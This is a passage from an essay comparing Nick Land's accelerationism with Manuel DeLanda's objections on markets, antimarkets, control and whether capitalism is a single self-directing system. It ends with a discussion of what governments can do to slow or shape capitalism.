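Land returned to the subject some thirty years later with Vincent Lê, a Melbourne philosopher. *Land Down Under* (Hurst, 2026) describes the launch of Lê's book on Land's accelerationism. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, which is undated but mentions Javier Milei's time in office in Argentina, Lê suggested that Deleuze and Guattari had retreated after *Anti-Oedipus*. He added that even in that book they had said states, nations and families return. Land answered that he did not care what they had wanted, that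 they had "absolutely zero authority" for him, and that he loved them only insofar as they were accelerationists.

This is harsher than what he said in 1994, but it has the same effect on DeLanda's argument. Showing that Deleuze and Guattari became more cautious does not prove that caution is right. Whether strata come back harder depends on what happens to movements, armies and economies, and their change of mind is at most a reason to investigate. By the same reasoning, their earlier enthusiasm does not support Land's position.

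Land has moved some way towards DeLanda on the facts. He told Lê that the "restoration of containment" is the other side of capitalism's story, and he wondered whether this was the same as reterritorialization. He said China was extremely good at stopping capitalism, released it after a century of humiliation and has since tried to contain it again. But he treats the return of old structures as an obstacle to capital, whereas DeLanda treated it as a reason to break structures down more slowly.

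DeLanda has also distanced himself from the vocabulary of 1994. In 2003, he told *CTheory* that he had always thought "post-human" a "very silly" word and had never used it. He still rejected any account of reality that admits only what humans can observe. For example, a film-maker who shoots a budding flower at one frame an hour can reveal a movement that nobody sees in real time. DeLanda held that human experience could not be the whole context, but he did not want to call it unreal.

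DeLanda's view that wholes made of interacting parts have causal powers of their own answers part of Land's objection to "we". A self or a group can be the product of strata, as Land said, and still make decisions that change what happens. Its origins are a reason to suspect its advice, but they do not show that the advice is wrong or that no one exists who could follow it.

### Caution, control and the missing "we"

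Land's point about control is harder to answer. If nobody can predict or control what happens at a bifurcation, DeLanda needs to explain how anyone can approach one carefully. His best explanation is an example about soil from the 2003 interview. A little phosphorus feeds the soil and too much poisons it, and the threshold varies with the type of soil, so people have to find it by experiment. A farmer can do this carefully by adding a small amount and watching the result, which requires control over the dose but not over the outcome.

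The example works because a farmer can spoil one field and do better in the next. DeLanda likewise knew his own limits with drugs because he had passed them several times and recovered. A whole society, though, may not get another try. His advice to live near a bifurcation without crossing it assumes that people know roughly where it is, but by his own account they often cannot know this in advance.

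Someone also has to set the dose, and it is less obvious that anyone can do this for an economy than for a person taking mushrooms. *A Thousand Plateaus* gives Land some support here. Deleuze and Guattari write that there is "no Power regulating the flows themselves" and that nobody dominates the growth of the money supply. But they add that banks govern the conversion of credit into money that people can spend, and that the interest rate matters here. Banks can therefore influence the flows without controlling them, which is enough for caution if institutions are willing to use that influence. DeLanda could have made this argument at Warwick, but Stivale does not report that he did.

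Land has the opposite difficulty. If "Meltdown" is only a forecast, it needs no "we", and there is no reason to ask for tools to help along something that will happen anyway. But then Land has no grounds for objecting to cautious people, who are as much a part of the process as anyone else. In the discussion he went beyond forecasting when he said that there were tools to use. He also criticized responsibility as something people cling to, which implies that they could let go of it. His silence may have been theatre or a refusal of Benjamin's terms, but he did not give the example that his own reply had promised.

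Later critics have made similar complaints. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani defends his rude attack on Land by saying that politeness towards a position that immunizes itself against reasons is a form of complicity. A Lithuanian article, *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, argues that Land's reading of Deleuze and Guattari is problematic and that contradictions in his philosophy give good reason to doubt the separation of capital from human subjectivity that he celebrates.

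Land no longer dismisses the problem. In conversation with Lê, he compared it to the Calvinist puzzle of how people can act freely if God has already settled everything. He thought providence had the stronger case, but he said it "simply can't be right" to solve the puzzle by abolishing agency, a question he thought nobody could abandon. He also said he would be a "brother" to communists who recommend accelerating capitalism, even if they expect a different outcome than he does. Recommending something assumes that people can choose whether to do it, so Land now relies on something like the "we" he objected to in 1994.

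## Capitalism as a runaway machine intelligence, and DeLanda's objections

In 1994 DeLanda and Land argued about how fast to go. DeLanda returned to Warwick on 3 May 1996 and gave a talk in which he denied that capitalism is a single process that anyone could speed up or slow down. This raised a different difficulty for Land, whose position was not yet called accelerationism, though DeLanda did not mention him in the talk.

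### A critic's word

The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys coined the name "accelerationism" as a criticism. Lê's Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026) traces it to Noys's 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, which applies it to a strand of French theory that hoped to radicalize capitalism on the principle of "the worse the better". The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) dates the coinage to 2008 and says Noys was describing Land. According to Lê, however, the 2010 book did not name Land, and Noys made the connection explicit only in *Malign Velocities* (2014).

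The main French source is a passage in *Anti-Oedipus*. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path might instead lead further into the market, and took from Nietzsche the phrase "accelerate the process". Jean-François Lyotard went further. *A Marxist heresy?*, a review essay in Radical Philosophy, recounts that he thought capitalism would die of its own excess and never of a bad conscience. It also reports that Noys called what Land's circle made of these ideas in the 1990s "Deleuzian Thatcherism".

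In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams adopted the word "accelerationism" for the left in their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics". They thought the left had lost the ability to imagine a future, and they wanted to use the infrastructure capitalism had built as a starting point for a post-capitalist society. The Radical Philosophy essay points out that their key idea is repurposing, and that steering a process is different from speeding it up.

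In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land dismissed left accelerationism. He held that nobody can separate capitalism from technological acceleration, because whatever keeps a society accelerating is essentially capital. This makes his claim true by definition, so no event could count against it. If a socialist country outpaced its capitalist rivals, Land would have to call its economy capital.

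Few people now declare themselves accelerationists, Noys (2025) observes in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*. He finds the word in use among far-right attackers who hope to hasten social conflict, and among "effective accelerationists", who want companies to develop AI without regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who supports the second group, lists Land as a "patron saint", according to Sobchak in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*. But Andreessen insists in his 2023 manifesto that the machinery of technology and capital works for people, which is nearly the opposite of what Land believes. Noys traces effective accelerationism to Land and science fiction, and neither he nor The New Yorker mentions DeLanda in connection with it. DeLanda's objections below date from 1992 to 2003, before the word "accelerationism" was current, and address the premises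 of Land's argument rather than the later movement.

### Land's argument

In *Teleoplexy* (Urbanomic, 2014), Land starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who explained capital as a detour. A fisherman who stops fishing for a week to weave a net goes hungry at first but catches more afterwards. Saving is part of the same act as improving one's tools, and Land infers that technology and economics are barely separable once growth has taken off. Land's 2017 essay presents this as a circuit of positive feedback in which commerce and industry stimulate each other. The circuit grows in order to grow, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master."

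In his conversation with Land, Lê added that competing producers have to put most of their profits back into better machinery, or they lose to others who do. On this account, machinery began as a means of giving people what they want, but improving it becomes the purpose of production. Land agreed with most of this. In a 2017 interview quoted in Tuomas's *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (2022), he also said that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same process. The New Yorker reports that he told a gathering in San Francisco that history has a destination, though not one meant for humans. When Lê suggested that politics can only speed up or slow down the journey there, Land said that was exactly right.

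The argument therefore has five premises: capitalism is one system with positive feedback at its core, competition turns its means into ends, the process is already a form of artificial intelligence, it has a direction, and human politics can only delay it.

### One system or many

DeLanda's work supplies the positive feedback in the first premise, for example in his account of artillery and conquest, but it contradicts the claim that capitalism is one system. He may have changed his mind. According to the introduction to his 1992 interview with Mondo 2000, his next book would trace capitalism as a self-organizing system. By the time of the Warwick talk, *Markets, Antimarkets and Network Economics* (1996), he thought that no such overall system existed.

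DeLanda relied mainly on Fernand Braudel, a French historian of economic life. Braudel found that from the thirteenth century on, the people who made great fortunes in foreign trade, wholesale and finance had manipulated supply and demand. He reserved the word "capitalism" for them and called their institutions antimarkets. Most new ideas began at a lower level, among small shops and producers. For instance, small businesses started the first cotton revolution, and the holders of capital took it over later.

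The two levels coordinate people in different ways. A farmer with one stall among a hundred has to accept the going price, and people learn from that price what is scarce without anyone being in charge. A firm with only two or three rivals sets its own price by adding a mark-up to its costs, while trying to guess how the others will respond. Its managers give orders. Following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, DeLanda argued that such firms are as hierarchical and centrally planned as any government office. In a Budapest talk later that year, which McCarty (1997) circulated on a mailing list, he said that the only place where we know how prices form themselves is the spot in town where people gather every Saturday. In the 2003 interview with *CTheory*, he denied that "the market" in general exists.

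DeLanda was arguing against both free-marketeers and Marxists. Free-marketeers count every private firm as part of the market, however large it is, while Marxists treat any use of money as part of capitalism. Both objections apply to Land, whether or not they are right, because he shares the free-marketeers' admiration for unplanned order and the Marxists' belief in a single system that absorbs everything.

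### Silicon Valley and Route 128

DeLanda's main modern example comes from AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley researcher who compared Silicon Valley with the electronics industry along Route 128 near Boston. Each region had a famous technical university nearby, Stanford for Silicon Valley and MIT for Route 128. In Silicon Valley, small specialist firms competed hard but also learned from one another. Engineers were more loyal to their craft and region than to an employer, and they changed jobs often, taking new knowledge with them. Around Route 128, a few large corporations did almost everything for themselves. They kept secrets even from their customers and suppliers, expected loyalty from their staff, and passed information up and down a chain of command.

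Silicon Valley and Route 128 were both centres of high technology in the 1970s. Watkins, in *The Silicon Valley and Its History*, records that Route 128 was stagnating by the 1980s, while Silicon Valley went through its own economic shocks and came out as the world leader. The word "capitalism" applies equally to both places, so it cannot explain why one did better. DeLanda attributes the difference to their different mixtures of markets and antimarkets.

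The comparison is weaker evidence that markets outperform antimarkets. Engineers who share what they know and join trade associations are not coordinating their work through prices, so much of what helped Silicon Valley was not a market in DeLanda's sense. His contrast between planning and trading also depends on a sharp distinction between what happens inside a firm and what happens outside it, which Saxenian rejects in *Inside-Out*. DeLanda also said that the region's growth owed very little to large flows of government and military money, which is hard to reconcile with his war book, where he stresses the army's part in developing the transistor. Land could accept the whole story, since he would expect competition to favour the region where knowledge moved faster.

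In 2003 John Protevi suggested to DeLanda that Deleuze and Guattari cared more about production than about exchange. DeLanda admitted that "market/antimarket" made his point sound as if it were only about exchange, and said he probably would not use the pair again. He kept the distinction but now contrasted economies of scale, in which large plants use routine labour to make things cheaply, with economies of agglomeration, in which small skilled firms benefit from being near one another, as in Silicon Valley and the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. The difference affects workers' bargaining power. A firm with expensive machines and unskilled staff can threaten to replace anyone who complains. In a firm of fewer than a hundred people that needs little capital, a skilled worker can bargain, or leave and start a business. DeLanda said that the "blanket concept" of capitalism hides these differences.

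Protevi accepted the distinction between markets and antimarkets but questioned how DeLanda used it. DeLanda credited markets with bringing strangers, foreign goods and new ideas into closed societies. Protevi thought Braudel would credit long-distance trade, which antimarkets dominated even when it took place in the same town square as the local market. If so, large merchants did much of the uprooting that Land calls deterritorialization. Part of Land's account would then hold, but planners would be central to it and open competition marginal.

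### How firm is the objection?

In a 1996 talk, DeLanda presented his view as a guess and proposed testing it by filling a computer simulation with virtual markets, antimarkets and government agencies and letting them interact. If something like a capitalist system emerged, researchers would be justified in believing in one. He reported no such experiment in the talk. By 2003 he had taken a firmer position, saying that his theory of what exists rules out totalities such as "society as a whole". The earlier position is easier to defend. Since DeLanda accepted self-organizing wholes elsewhere, he needed evidence, not just a principle, to rule one out here.

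Land had a possible answer before DeLanda gave the talk. Lyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, quotes Land's 1992 book on Bataille, which says there has never been "capitalism" as an achieved system, because political intervention has always restrained competition. Land can therefore agree that real economies are mixed and still maintain that capitalism is the tendency that the rest of the mixture holds back. This answer accounts for restraint by governments but not by antimarkets, since Braudel's great merchants restrained competition and were themselves the capitalists, not an outside restraint on capitalism.

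### Two readings of Hayek

Land draws his economics mainly from the Austrian school. He told Lê that he felt closest to Friedrich Hayek, who described how order can arise without a plan, but that Ludwig von Mises's *Human Action* had no equal as a system. DeLanda also draws on Hayek. In 2003 he credited Hayek and Herbert Simon with the idea that markets work by using local information, which particular buyers and sellers have and a central planner lacks. DeLanda and Land both conclude that central planning fails, a conclusion Land had admired in DeLanda's war book.

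But DeLanda applies the conclusion to General Motors as well as to governments. He told *CTheory* that Hayek's account does not cover large corporations, which act strategically, and therefore cannot justify a globalization that is mostly their work. Land is much less suspicious of corporate command. He admires the blogger Curtis Yarvin's thought experiment of a state organized as a corporation with tradable shares, though he values the question behind it more than Yarvin's answer. DeLanda's reasoning implies that such a state would also be a planner.

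Mises is also an awkward ally for Land. Lê pointed out that Mises repeatedly rejected the idea of the market as an autonomous machine and traced everything in it to the conscious decisions of individuals, and Land did not dispute this.

### Means, ends and machines

DeLanda's work is compatible with the second premise, within limits. Small producers who cannot set their prices have to match their rivals' improvements or go out of business, but large firms have more choice. In the 1996 talk, DeLanda described telephone companies that had laid optical fibre but resisted getting rid of hardware switches because the companies made their money from services that used the switches. The competition in Lê's account is therefore weakest among the firms that own the most machinery. Land himself complains that societies treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs and spend the eggs on other things.

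Lê compares the reversal of means and ends to the instrumental convergence thesis, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro. According to this thesis, an intelligent agent will seek certain things, such as resources, whatever its final goal is. Lê thinks Bostrom and Omohundro should have added that the means become the real goal, but that step needs its own argument. Almost everybody finds money useful, for example, but most people still want it for the sake of something else.

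The third premise is also compatible with DeLanda's work but does not follow from it. He described markets as self-organizing wholes and took seriously the idea that liquids are natural computers. By that standard, an economy can process information. But a liquid can compute without having aims, and Land's version requires a single intelligence, whereas DeLanda sees many processes of different kinds.

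Interviewed by Dekeyser in *On Giving Up on This World*, the media theorist Andrew Culp said that Land's essay "Machinic Desire" relies on an opposition between humans and machines that makes no sense in Deleuze and Guattari's philosophy, which treats nature, people and industry as parts of the same production. Land has said that Deleuze and Guattari have no authority for him, so the charge of misreading them does not refute him. But it does point to a gap in his argument, because if people are working parts of the circuit, calling them its host does not explain how the circuit would keep going without them.

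Culp also argues that markets, private property and a corporate state, which Land came to favour, are basic means by which capitalism ties people down again. In the same interview, he cites DeLanda when asking whether capitalism is the most extensive assemblage ever constructed, although DeLanda had refused in 2003 to treat capitalism as a single thing.

### Destination and progress

DeLanda's work contradicts the fourth premise. In 1992 he chose to see natural history as layers that simply accumulate on top of one another, rather than as a ladder of perfection leading from rocks to life, then to consciousness and some kind of super-consciousness. He said that he did not believe in a progressive logic of human history either. Tyler lists a 1998 London talk by DeLanda titled "History without Essentialism and Teleology". DeLanda likewise rejected the Marxist idea that networks of small firms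 are a late stage of capitalism, because such networks have existed alongside large hierarchical firms for at least a thousand years.

Land might reply that he does not believe in progress either, at least not for people, and that a process can have a destination without improving anything. DeLanda's concept of attractors allows for such a process, up to a point. But a system may have several attractors, and if tiny fluctuations at a bifurcation decide which one it reaches, nobody can know that history is heading for machine intelligence. Tuomas objects on more practical grounds that Land's vision of a technological singularity leaves out the climate crisis.

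### What governments can do

The fifth premise also conflicts with DeLanda's work. DeLanda thinks markets go through booms and busts rather than settling by themselves into a perfect balance that governments could only disturb. He told *CTheory* that this leaves "plenty of room for governments to intervene". In 1996 he defended antitrust law against George Gilder, a technology writer who thought monopolies were temporary and expected cheap bandwidth to end Microsoft's dominance. DeLanda answered that Microsoft could buy whatever companies it needed to stay powerful. He thought the break-up of the telephone company AT&T in 1984 had helped technology to develop. The break-up also changed who ran the telephone network, so its effect went beyond speed.

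Land has two arguments for his position. In the 2017 essay he says that the time available for decisions is shrinking, so institutions agree to act only when it is too late. He told Lê that capitalism also grows when rival powers fail to cooperate. He said it began in northern Italy, where technicians and military engineers could take their inventions from one city-state to another, and no city could risk letting its rivals gain the advantage. This account resembles DeLanda's own history of artillery, and it gives good reason to expect that a single government will struggle to hold back a useful technology.

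It does not show that politics can only cause delay, and some of Land's statements suggest otherwise. He told Lê that property in the ordinary sense exists by permission of a political authority, and that a theory of capitalism has to explain how capital defends itself politically. In the 2017 essay, by contrast, the circuit "appeals to nothing beyond itself". His example of China also counts against him, because if a government can hold capitalism back until foreign powers intervene, it is hard to say how that differs from preventing it.
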